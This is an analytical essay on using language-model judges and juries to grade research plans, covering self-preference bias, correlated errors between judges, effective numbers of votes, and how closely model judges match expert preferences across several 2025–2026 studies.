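Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favor its own outputs or those of its model family. It can occur even when the judge doesn't recognize its own writing. A model that gives weight to detailed error analysis will probably include it in its own plans and give higher grades to other plans that include it. This makes the bias hard to separate from a legitimate assessment of quality.

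The Meta study's three judges also wrote plans that all three graded, which makes it possible to look for self-preference. On machine-learning goals, they gave these scores to plans by GPT-5-Thinking and Claude-4.1-Opus:

| Judge | GPT-5-Thinking's plans | Claude-4.1-Opus's plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 45.5 | 27.3 | 18.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 57.2 | 44.0 | 13.2 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 36.7 | 29.4 | 7.3 |

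All three judges put GPT-5-Thinking ahead, so self-preference affects only the size of its lead. The lead was largest when GPT-5-Thinking was the judge, smallest when the judge came from Claude's family, and in between when the judge was Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose family was not in the comparison.

This could still be due to differences in strictness, because stricter judges give everyone lower scores. A fairer test adjusts for each judge's strictness and the overall quality of each author's plans. The table below shows how the three judges scored their own and each other's plans.

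| Author of the plans | Claude-4-Sonnet as judge | Gemini-2.5-Pro as judge | GPT-5-Thinking as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 24.2 | 39.0 | 21.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 24.1 | 44.7 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 36.7 | 57.2 | 45.5 |

If judges differed only in strictness, each score would be close to its row total times its column total, divided by the total of all nine scores. For GPT-5-Thinking's grades of its own plans, this gives 139.4 × 91.7 / 317.6 = 40.2. The actual score was 45.5, or 5.3 points higher. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored its own plans 3.3 points above the expected value, and Claude-4-Sonnet scored its own 1.5 points above. In the same calculation for preprints and medicine, the excess is 5 to 6 points for GPT-5-Thinking, nearly 4 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and about 2 for Claude-4-Sonnet.

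There were only three judges, but each favored its own plans in all three fields, which is hard to attribute to chance. The calculation probably understates the effect, because each judge's score for its own plans also raises the expected value. The calculation cannot show whether the judges were wrong, since GPT-5-Thinking might have detected real strengths in its plans that the other two missed.

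A judge's bias toward its own plans can affect close rankings. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored its own plans about the same as Claude-4.1-Opus's (44.7 and 44.0), but the other two judges put Claude-4.1-Opus clearly ahead.

The simplest remedy is to leave out any judge related to a system under test. In the Meta study, GPT-5-Thinking led the trained Qwen model by 15.0 points with all three judges and by 11.4 points without its own vote. The main comparison, between the trained and untrained Qwen models, doesn't need this correction because none of the three judges belongs to the Qwen family.

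In *IdeaScientist*, Liu and colleagues test a system for proposing solutions to research problems, using Qwen3.6-27B both to run the system and to score its proposals. The system beat the best open-source rival by 14.0%. Self-preference probably had little effect on that result, because both ran on Qwen3.6-27B. The system also beat research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, by 5.9% and 5.1%, but these leads are more doubtful. The three judges in the Meta study raised their own scores by about 7% to 13% over the expected values. The scales differ, but a bias of similar size could account for the whole of either lead. Liu and colleagues mention self-preference as a known problem and checked their metrics with cross-evaluation and human annotation, but the main scores come from Qwen alone.

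Newer models have since replaced all three judges in the Meta study, so the sizes of their biases may not carry over. Evaluators should measure the bias of the particular judge they use rather than assume that newer models are fairer. In the TASTE results, swapping the proposals moved Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24 points and Fable 5 by 4, although the two models came out within four months of each other.

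## What a jury adds to a single judge

Evaluators use a jury because they hope the quirks of different models will partly cancel out. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and in most tests they make many of the same ones.

### Averages and votes

Goel and colleagues averaged their three judges' scores for rubric grading. To compare the jury with the experts, they took the judges' majority vote on each goal.

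Averaging the judges' scores and taking a majority vote on each item can give different results. The judges gave the untrained model's tool-documentation plan 8 of 30 possible passes, for an average score of 27%. Only two of the ten rubric items received at least two passes, so a majority vote would have given it 20%.

An average also reflects the size of each judge's preference. If two judges score plan A one point higher than plan B and the third scores plan B four points higher, plan B wins on the average but plan A wins the vote. A vote therefore limits how much one eccentric judge can distort the result, but it counts narrow and strong preferences equally.

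The main argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. Suppose every judge has the same chance p of being right, p is above 50%, and the judges' errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the jury and approaches 100%. For three judges it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote of three judges is right when two or all three of them are right. If the judges are independent and each is right 60% of the time, like the best model in TASTE, the vote would be right 65% of the time with three judges and 73% with nine.

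If each judge is right less than half the time, a larger jury does worse under majority vote. Five leading models were right about 47% of the time on the same-question pairs when Baig and colleagues hid the question. Nine independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 43% of the time. If all the judges make identical errors, a jury of any size is only as accurate as one judge.

### The experiment behind the method

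The Meta study's jury follows a method from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024). *Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed the method as an alternative to GPT-4, then the usual model judge. The researchers tested a jury of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) on six datasets. In five, the judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and in the sixth they compared chatbots' replies.

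The table shows agreement with human annotators on three of the question sets, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Jury of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The jury beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less to run. It beat its own best member by much less, at most 0.014, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did better than the jury. The jury's lead was clearer when ranking chatbots. Its ranking correlated at 0.917 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

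Some of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed about 70% of the gap with the jury. Checking an answer against a reference is also much simpler than judging a research plan.

### How many votes a jury is worth

Correlated errors reduce the value of each extra judge, and a standard formula shows by how much. Let every judge's error have variance σ², and let r be the mean correlation between two judges' errors. The average of k judges' errors then has variance

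(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

because each judge's error varies on its own and also moves together with the errors of the k − 1 others. The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0, every judge counts in full, and with r = 1, the whole jury counts as one judge. As the jury grows, n_eff approaches 1/r, so a jury with r = 0.4 never counts as more than 2.5 independent judges. This correction is the same as the design effect for experts who each rated 12 pairs of plans.

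Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine judges from seven model families. The main task was language inference. A judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and a judge made an error if it disagreed with their most common label. Over 1,000 items, r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

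9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 items from each of three other datasets. SNLI is another inference dataset. The task in AlphaNLI is to pick the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench it is to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Jury's accuracy | Best single judge | Expected from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
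| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The jury beat its best member only in the main test, by a negligible 0.2 points. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items in that test, and they were right on 90.9% of these. They were therefore wrong on about one unanimous item in 11. If the judges had made their errors independently, that rate would have been about one in 5,000.

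When Kohli looked only at the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. This suggests that ambiguous items alone don't explain why the judges err together.

Three judges with the same r would be worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68 votes. A jury like the one in the Meta study might be worth less. Kohli's judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which come from the same three companies as the Meta jury. Their errors had pairwise correlations of 0.60, 0.59 and 0.52, an average of 0.57, so these three would be worth 1.4 votes.

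Adding many more judges hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes on the same three inference datasets.

None of these tasks involved research plans. A plan can succeed or fail in many more ways than an inference item with two or three possible answers, so judges might notice different problems and make less similar errors. But they might also all overrate the same impressive-sounding methods.

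### Why judges make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. The most similar pair in Kohli's main test was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. On one public leaderboard, they compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from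 different companies.

A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the mistake as correct. When Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers, each judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. If the same holds for research plans, a jury could fail a plan because it contained an insight that none of the jurors understood.

Asking judges to reason first does not make them more independent. In Kohli's main test, it raised the correlation between judges (r) from 0.391 to 0.456. Similar judges are even less independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, all-Qwen3 juries had error correlations of at least 0.94, so three such judges were worth little more than one vote.

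Measured correlations can also be too high. If the human label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. Kohli's 100 labels per item limit this problem, but three experts per research plan would not, especially if they agreed as little as the experts on the Meta panel did. An n_eff calculated from such labels would probably be too low.

### Evidence from scientific judgement

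The closest test on scientific work comes from peer review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 between two human reviewers and 0.15 between a model and a human.

Model judges can agree closely without sharing errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three model judges checked whether reviews had caught errors planted in papers, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. They agreed mostly because they were all checking against the same record of each planted error.

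Reviewers scoring a paper have no such record. A rough calculation can separate the agreement that comes from the paper's quality from the rest. Assume that human reviewers' scores have only quality in common, and that their errors are unrelated to one another's and to the models'. The correlation that quality alone would produce between the two models is then 0.15² / 0.14 = 0.16. The correlation between their errors is

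(0.49 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.39

This is almost the same as Kohli's figure, but the match is partly luck. With only 60 papers, the uncertainty in the 0.49 alone would allow a figure anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. "Error" here also means any judgment the models share with each other but not with the humans, which could include correct judgments about strengths the reviewers missed.

Other studies also found that models agreed more with one another than with human evaluators. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had three models assess the individual points made in peer reviews. The models' chance-corrected agreement on whether a point was significant was 0.83 to 0.88 with one another, but 0.43 to 0.55 with scientists. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared three model judges with three senior law students on analyses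 of human rights cases. The models were consistent with one another but only weakly aligned with the students.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with another kind of automated rubric grader. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by Jev, a grader of this other kind. Possible explanations include similar training and a tendency to read rubrics too literally.

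These results make it likely that three judges of research plans are equivalent to fewer than three independent votes, but they don't establish whether the effective number is closer to one or two.

### The Meta jury against its best member

Goel and colleagues compared each judge's overall preference on the panel's goals with the majority preference of the experts.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts' majority |
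|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% ± 9.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.9% ± 9.2 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 50.0% ± 10.6 |
| Majority vote of the three | 69.2% ± 9.4 |

The jury scored 2.8 points higher than the average of its members (66.4%) and 6.1 points lower than GPT-5-Thinking. The margins of error are wide enough that the gap between the jury and GPT-5-Thinking could easily be due to chance. The two may also have been scored on different goals. Their margins of error suggest about 81 goals for GPT-5-Thinking and 92 for the jury, probably because ties were excluded. The jury's score may therefore include some close calls that GPT-5-Thinking left as ties.

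A weak member could lower the jury's accuracy. If the third judge guesses at random, its vote changes nothing when the other two agree and picks the right side half the time when they disagree. The jury's accuracy is then the average of the other two judges' accuracy, however correlated their errors are. For GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro, that average is 74.6%. The actual jury scored about five points lower, so Claude-4-Sonnet's votes may have done slightly more harm than random guesses, although this difference is also within the margin of error.

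Goel and colleagues could not have known at the start to drop Claude-4-Sonnet and use GPT-5-Thinking alone, because it took 225 hours of expert work to find out which judge matched the experts best. Until then, they had tracked their progress with rubric grades from Claude-4-Sonnet, whose preferences turned out to match the experts' least.

Choosing the best judge after seeing the results also inflates its score. If GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro were equally good, and chance affected their results independently, the higher scorer would on average be about 2.7 points above its true level. The chosen judge's lead over the jury would probably be smaller with a second panel.

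The best judge may also differ between fields. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the weakest judges of whether the summary was complete. GPT-5-Thinking's result on machine-learning plans is therefore limited evidence that it would be the best judge of medical plans.

### The case for using a jury anyway

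When nobody knows which judge is best, a jury should be compared with a judge picked at random. Juries usually do better. The nine judges in Kohli's main test had an average accuracy of 67.5%, and the jury reached 72.0%. Using a jury gives up the possible gain from picking the best judge in order to avoid relying on the worst.

A jury's protection against one judge's preferences is most useful for system-level results, because adding goals cannot remove a preference that is consistent across them. On the preprint goals, a study would have reported a clear failure for the trained model if Claude-4-Sonnet had been the only judge, and a clear success if Gemini-2.5-Pro had been.

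The jury is mainly useful for showing that the result depends on the judge, and that someone should ask experts before drawing a conclusion. Its average of 50% isn't necessarily closer to the truth than a single judge's result.

Disagreement among judges also helps identify individual items that need checking. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous items but only 63.1% of the others. If people had labeled the 681 items on which the judges disagreed, about two-thirds of the total, accuracy would have risen from 72.0% to 97.1%, but 29 unanimous errors would have remained. An evaluator who sends split verdicts to experts should therefore also send a random sample of the unanimous ones.

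Finally, a jury limits the effect of self-preference. If one of three judges scores its own plans six points too high, those plans' average score rises by only two points. In a majority vote, the bias matters only when the other two judges disagree.

This protection is weaker when several judges are also contestants. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientists' requests, used three judges, two of which were also contestants. One of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the only judge to rank GPT-5.6 Sol first. It gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. That score lowered Claude Opus 5's average from 8.2 to 7.6. The median, 8.15, would have fallen much less.

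### Weights, exclusions and debates

Giving better judges more weight can improve a jury. On one task in *Who Judges the Judge?*, a plain average of the judges scored 0.58 for agreement with human ratings, the best single judge scored 0.63, and a weighted average scored 0.65. Choosing and weighting the judges separately for each text did better still.

Kohli's results are less encouraging. Weighting judges by accuracy raised the jury's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% in the main test and made no difference on the other three datasets. Weights that also accounted for correlated errors raised accuracy by 1.4 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Any such scheme needs human labels to set the weights, and 100 research goals are probably too few to set them reliably.

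Choosing different members may work better than adjusting their weights. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with judges that were less accurate individually but whose errors were less similar to the others'. This increased a related measure of the jury's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The gain in accuracy is small, and choosing members this way also requires human labels.

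Combining judges may help most when they are weak. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested models on rating debate speeches. Combining weaker judges improved the results by about five points, while combining strong ones had no effect.

Evaluators who leave out a contestant as a judge should also leave out the rest of its model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions, and judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. Estimates of how much this changes the final results differ:

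- In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), no judge graded its own answers, but the choice of model families on the jury still changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced jury.
- In *DistressBench* (2026), which compares 25 models on supporting people in crisis, leaving out each contestant's own family hardly changed the ranking. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.945, and the same model stayed first.

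The effect probably depends on how close the contestants are. Excluding judges can also create a problem if each contestant has a different jury. GPT-5-Thinking was the strictest judge in the Meta study, so removing it only when grading its own plans would give those plans a more lenient jury than their rivals had. Removing it for every contestant is fairer.

Judges can also discuss a case before voting. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes ChatEval, in which several model judges with different assigned personas debate a text's quality, and their final judgments are combined by voting or averaging. Debate could help if one judge spots a flaw the others missed. But it also makes the votes less independent, since one judge's confident mistake can spread to the others.

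*Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that debate made judges more biased. Their judgments became less consistent in the first round for every type of bias tested and showed little sign of recovering in later rounds. Evaluators who use debate should therefore record each judge's verdict before the discussion starts, as Baig and colleagues did with their human researchers, so they can check whether the debate helped.

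## How closely model judges match experts' preferences

The jury in the Meta study chose the same plan as the majority of the experts on 69.2% of goals. Some of that agreement would have arisen by chance, because the experts and the judges both tended to prefer the trained model's plans. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.297. Goel and colleagues conclude that model judges are noisy on single goals but useful in aggregate. Other studies from 2026 differ on how noisy individual judgments are. In some, model judges match experts about as well as experts match one another, and in others they do little better than chance.

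### The Meta judges and the panel

The raw agreement and the kappa together show how much agreement chance alone would have produced. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ)

For the jury, the agreement expected by chance is (0.692 − 0.297) / (1 − 0.297) = 0.56. The jury's actual agreement of 69.2% was about 13 percentage points higher, out of a possible 44.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement |
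|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 ± 0.20 | 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 ± 0.23 | 64% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 ± 0.16 | 46% |
| Majority vote of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 ± 0.20 | 56% |

GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro have nearly the same raw agreement but quite different kappas. Gemini chose the trained model more often, so it had more agreement by chance. If the experts' majority favors the trained model on a share e of goals and the judge does so on a share j, chance agreement is

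ej + (1 − e)(1 − j)

On the full machine-learning test set, j was 62.2% for GPT-5-Thinking and 80.0% for Gemini. Putting either figure into the formula gives an e of about 74%, which can be used to estimate how often each judge agreed with the experts on each kind of goal.

| Judge | Agreement where experts preferred the trained model's plan | Agreement where experts preferred the untrained model's plan |
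|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75% | 75% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87% | 38% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 44% | 66% |

These estimates are rough, particularly in the last column, which is based on just over 20 goals per judge. But they suggest that much of Gemini's raw agreement with the experts came from favoring the same model they did, and that it was poor at identifying the exceptions.

In a more extreme case, Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with the experts' majority 78.0% of the time on whether the goal's requirements were addressed, yet its kappa was −0.085. The calculated chance agreement is 79.7%, slightly higher than the actual agreement. The counts below are invented, but they reproduce both figures almost exactly.

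| | Claude prefers trained plan | Claude prefers untrained plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer trained plan | 78 | 5 | 83 |
| Experts prefer untrained plan | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

In this example, Claude and the experts agree only on goals where both prefer the trained model's plan. Claude disagrees with the experts on all 17 goals where they prefer the other plan. A judge that always chose the trained model's plan would do better, with 83% agreement and a kappa of 0.

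Goel and colleagues' suggestion that negative kappas reflect systematic disagreement with the experts seems too strong in this case. If Claude had matched the experts on two of the 17 exceptions and the totals had stayed the same, kappa would have been 0.11.

GPT-5-Thinking predicted the experts' majority verdict better than chance, so the experts must have agreed somewhat about particular goals, even though their vote counts gave an estimated kappa between two experts of about −0.06 (standard error 0.06). If they had shared only a general preference for the trained model, their majority verdict would have varied randomly from goal to goal, and no judge could have predicted it better than chance.

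The amount of agreement can be small, because a majority of three is less noisy than one expert. Treat kappa as a correlation and the majority as an average. If two experts correlate at 0.07, a judge that captured everything they shared would correlate with the average of three experts at

√(3 × 0.07 / (1 + 2 × 0.07)) = 0.43

That is close to GPT-5-Thinking's 0.44. No real judge is likely to capture everything, so either the experts agreed more than their vote counts suggest, perhaps because of ties, or GPT-5-Thinking scored somewhat higher by chance.

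### Conflicting results from 2026

| Study | Material | Human raters | Agreement between humans | Agreement of model judges with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IdeaScientist* | 50 proposals from nine systems | Two experts | r = 0.56 | r = 0.51 to 0.59 for the best three of five judges |
| *InsightPro* | 72 ideas from six systems | Three experts | r = 0.57 | r = 0.43 to 0.59 for five judges |
| Artiles and colleagues | Ten pairs of research reports | 50 people with graduate degrees | 58% | 68% |
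| Baig and colleagues | 92 pairs of AI safety proposals | Ten safety researchers | 77% | 41% to 60% for 19 models |
| Bao and colleagues | Hypotheses based on scientists' own papers | 5,259 scientists | Not measured on these hypotheses | r no higher than 0.35, or 53% to 61% on pairs |

In the first three studies, model judges seem to match experts about as well as another human rater would. For *IdeaScientist*, the experts and the judges scored the same proposals on seven dimensions, and the correlations are averages across them. For *InsightPro*, they scored six dimensions, including importance, novelty and soundness. GPT-6 Astra's scores had the highest correlation with the experts', at 0.59, and Qwen3.8-27B's had the lowest, at 0.43. GPT-6 Astra had also written all 72 ideas, but a uniform bonus for its own writing would not have raised its correlation, because adding the same amount to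 every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

All three samples are small. For a single dimension, a correlation of 0.59 across 50 proposals has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.75. In the study by Artiles and colleagues, each of the ten pairs had five human votes. If the 68% is a share of those 50 votes, changing the judge's verdict on one pair with a four-to-one split would shift its score by three votes, or six points. The judge's ten-point lead over the human raters would then be equivalent to about two verdicts.

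The results on TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, were the opposite. Fable 5 matched 60% of the researchers' preferences, and the other 18 models were all within two standard deviations of chance. Even the 60% could be luck. With 92 pairs, a model whose preferences were unrelated to the researchers' would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The best of 19 such models would score about 60% on average if their preferences were also unrelated to one another's.

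Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result is more than luck. It rose from 48% to 60% when the model reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both tests.

The survey by Bao and colleagues is by far the largest of these studies. They gave the same rubric and rating scale to the scientists and to three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before answering. The search-based model did best, but no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension. The scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores, while the models rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale.

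Part of this failure comes from the scoring format, because two hypotheses often received nearly identical scores, making it hard to tell which one a judge preferred. When the judges compared two hypotheses directly, they picked the one the scientist had rated higher 53% to 61% of the time. However, their choices changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning.

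The researchers' incentives differ too. The three favorable results come from teams that used model judges to evaluate their own systems, so they needed the judges to be credible. Bao and colleagues were presenting their own trained judge, which looks better if ordinary judges do badly. These incentives could have affected which comparisons the researchers emphasized, though they don't make the figures wrong.

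### Is it just the mix of proposals?

A judge's correlation with experts, like the experts' agreement with each other, depends on how much the proposals differ in quality. *IdeaScientist* and *InsightPro* mixed proposals from several systems, whereas each scientist in the survey rated five answers to the same puzzle. This difference could easily explain a large gap in the results.

If two experts correlate at 0.56 with each other, then, as before, quality accounts for 56% of the variation in one expert's scores and noise for 44%. Averaging the two experts' scores halves the noise to 22% of that variation, so quality and noise now add up to 78%. The average therefore correlates with quality at √(0.56/0.78) = 0.85. A judge that correlates at 0.59 with the average must then correlate with quality at 0.59/0.85 = 0.70.

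If the proposals differed half as much in quality and the errors stayed the same size, the judge's correlation with quality would fall to 0.44 and the experts' average would correlate with quality at 0.62. The correlation between the judge and the experts' average would fall to 0.44 × 0.62 = 0.27. The same judge would then match the experts about as closely as the judges in the survey did, instead of as closely as a third expert would.

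This does not work for TASTE, because Baig and colleagues kept only the clear cases, where the differences were large enough for other researchers to agree 77% of the time. The models still mostly missed them.

Mixing systems may also help judges by giving them formatting clues. The ideas in the *InsightPro* sample did not share a common format, so a judge could partly tell the systems apart by layout and level of detail. In TASTE, one system wrote every proposal, which removes most of these clues. The models may have done worse there because they had to compare the content of the ideas.

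### One expert or an average

Studies also differ in what they compare the judge with. An average of several experts is easier to match than a single expert, because some of the experts' individual errors cancel out. If a judge correlates at r with one expert, and the experts correlate at ρ with one another, its correlation with the average of k experts is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

For *IdeaScientist*, the judges' correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 are with the average of two experts, while the 0.56 is between one expert and another. Averaging two experts raises a judge's correlation by a factor of √(2 / (1 + 0.56)) ≈ 1.13, so the judges would correlate with a single expert at about 0.45 to 0.52. For *InsightPro*, if the human scores are averages of all three experts, the same adjustment lowers GPT-6 Astra's correlation from 0.59 to 0.50, compared with 0.57 between experts.

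Compared like for like, the best model judges probably match an expert's preferences slightly less well than another expert would. The samples are too small to establish a gap of this size or to show that there is none.

The formula explains less about TASTE. Each preference there came from one researcher, which makes it harder to predict, but the other researchers faced the same difficulty when they reached 77%. Each rating in the survey also came from one scientist, and there is no proper human baseline. Bao and colleagues use the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, who were judging finished papers. When judging new hypotheses, a second biologist might agree with a paper's author much more or much less often than that.

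### Criteria that need a forecast

In the Meta study, raw agreement and kappa rank the criteria differently by how closely judges matched experts. Raw agreement was highest for whether a plan addresses every requirement. The raw figures therefore seem to support the plausible idea that judges do best on criteria they can check in the text and worst on those that involve predicting what will happen.

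| Criterion | Claude-4-Sonnet | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-5-Thinking | Mean raw agreement | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | −0.09 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 82% | 0.17 |
| Soundness | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 76% | 0.13 |
| Predicted outcomes | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Feasibility | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 69% | 0.20 |
| Clarity | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 60% | 0.21 |

Clarity has the lowest raw agreement but the highest mean kappa. Raw agreement on requirements is high mostly because the experts and the model judges both often preferred the trained model. On predicted outcomes, the criterion that most clearly calls for a forecast, GPT-5-Thinking had its best kappa, while the other two judges had kappas near zero. With so few goals, the differences between the mean kappas are too small to show which criterion is easiest.

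The other studies do not show a consistent pattern either. In *InsightPro*, soundness was the hardest dimension for the experts and every judge. In the survey, the judges came closest to the scientists when forecasting the probability that a hypothesis is true. Perhaps both groups based their forecasts on how familiar a hypothesis looked.

### Whose preferences?

Agreement may also depend on which experts provide the ratings. Three researchers supplied most of the TASTE labels, and people in the same community may agree with one another partly because they share views about which research is worthwhile. A model could know the technical literature without knowing those views.

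One way to test this explanation is to train a judge on the raters' own preferences, as Bao and colleagues did with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. They paired hypotheses rated by the same scientist, trained the model to predict which one the scientist had rated higher, and tested it on held-out pairs. The biology version was right 69% of the time on novelty, 67% on probability and 62% on feasibility. The much more elaborate o4-mini Deep Research judge reached only 43%, 55% and 41% on the general test set, partly because it gave so many similar scores.

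This suggests that scientists in a field share preferences that a model can learn from text but does not have by default. Those preferences also differ between novelty and feasibility. Models that learned only from novelty ratings did worse than chance on feasibility, at 41% to 49%, so a judge that applies a single standard of "good research" will probably misjudge novelty, feasibility or both.

A few examples in the prompt do not reliably substitute for training. Baig and colleagues showed models some of the safety researchers' earlier judgments, which helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. The models' justifications often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like.

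Model strength also matters. In *InsightPro*, stronger judges agreed more with the experts, and the judges in the survey were older than those in the other 2026 studies. But old or weak models cannot explain the low scores on TASTE, where neither Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol clearly beat chance, even though both are newer than any of the judges in *IdeaScientist*. The narrow group of raters and the uniform proposals seem more likely reasons.

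Low agreement with experts also does not prove that a model has poor research judgment, since a model may choose experiments well despite predicting a panel's preferences poorly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, with a separate model writing the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the 95% interval for its advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The task differs from TASTE in that the model sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next.

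### When noise averages out

Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better, and Goel and colleagues argue that model judges can identify the better one even if their judgments of single plans are unreliable. Averaging over many goals reduces random errors but not a consistent bias, so whether this works depends on which kind of error the judges make.

Suppose system A's plans are truly 0.3 points better than system B's on average. On each goal, a judge's estimate of the difference varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the judge often prefers the wrong plan. System B also writes longer plans, and a biased judge gives it 0.5 extra points for this. The table shows system A's average measured lead, with its 95% margin of error.

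| Number of goals | Random error only | Random error and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | −0.2 ± 0.4 |
| 400 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | −0.2 ± 0.2 |
| 1,600 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |

400 goals are enough to identify the better system if the only error is random, but with the bias, more goals only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. The average of a three-judge jury would still put system A ahead if one judge had the bias, but not if two did.

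The Meta judges made both random and systematic errors. GPT-5-Thinking seems to have disagreed with the experts about equally often whichever model the experts preferred, which is consistent with random error. Gemini leaned toward the trained model and Claude toward the untrained one. On the full machine-learning test set, the judges' win rates for the trained model ranged from 51.8% to 80.0%, a 28-point gap that is far too large to be random error given the published margins of about one point.

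The three judges' average, 64.7%, is reasonably close to the experts' 70%. But this happened because Gemini and Claude leaned in opposite directions, which they might not do for another pair of systems.

*IdeaScientist* offers better evidence that rankings can be reliable even when individual scores are noisy. In a blind comparison on 50 papers, two annotators preferred the trained system's proposals by a statistically significant margin to those of every rival except DeepScientist and the untrained version of the same system. Those two also came closest to it in the Qwen judge's quality scores, at 77.5 and 80.0 against 80.4, while every other rival scored below 76. The judge and the annotators therefore agreed on which systems were close to the trained one, even though the judges' scores for individual proposals matched the experts' only moderately.

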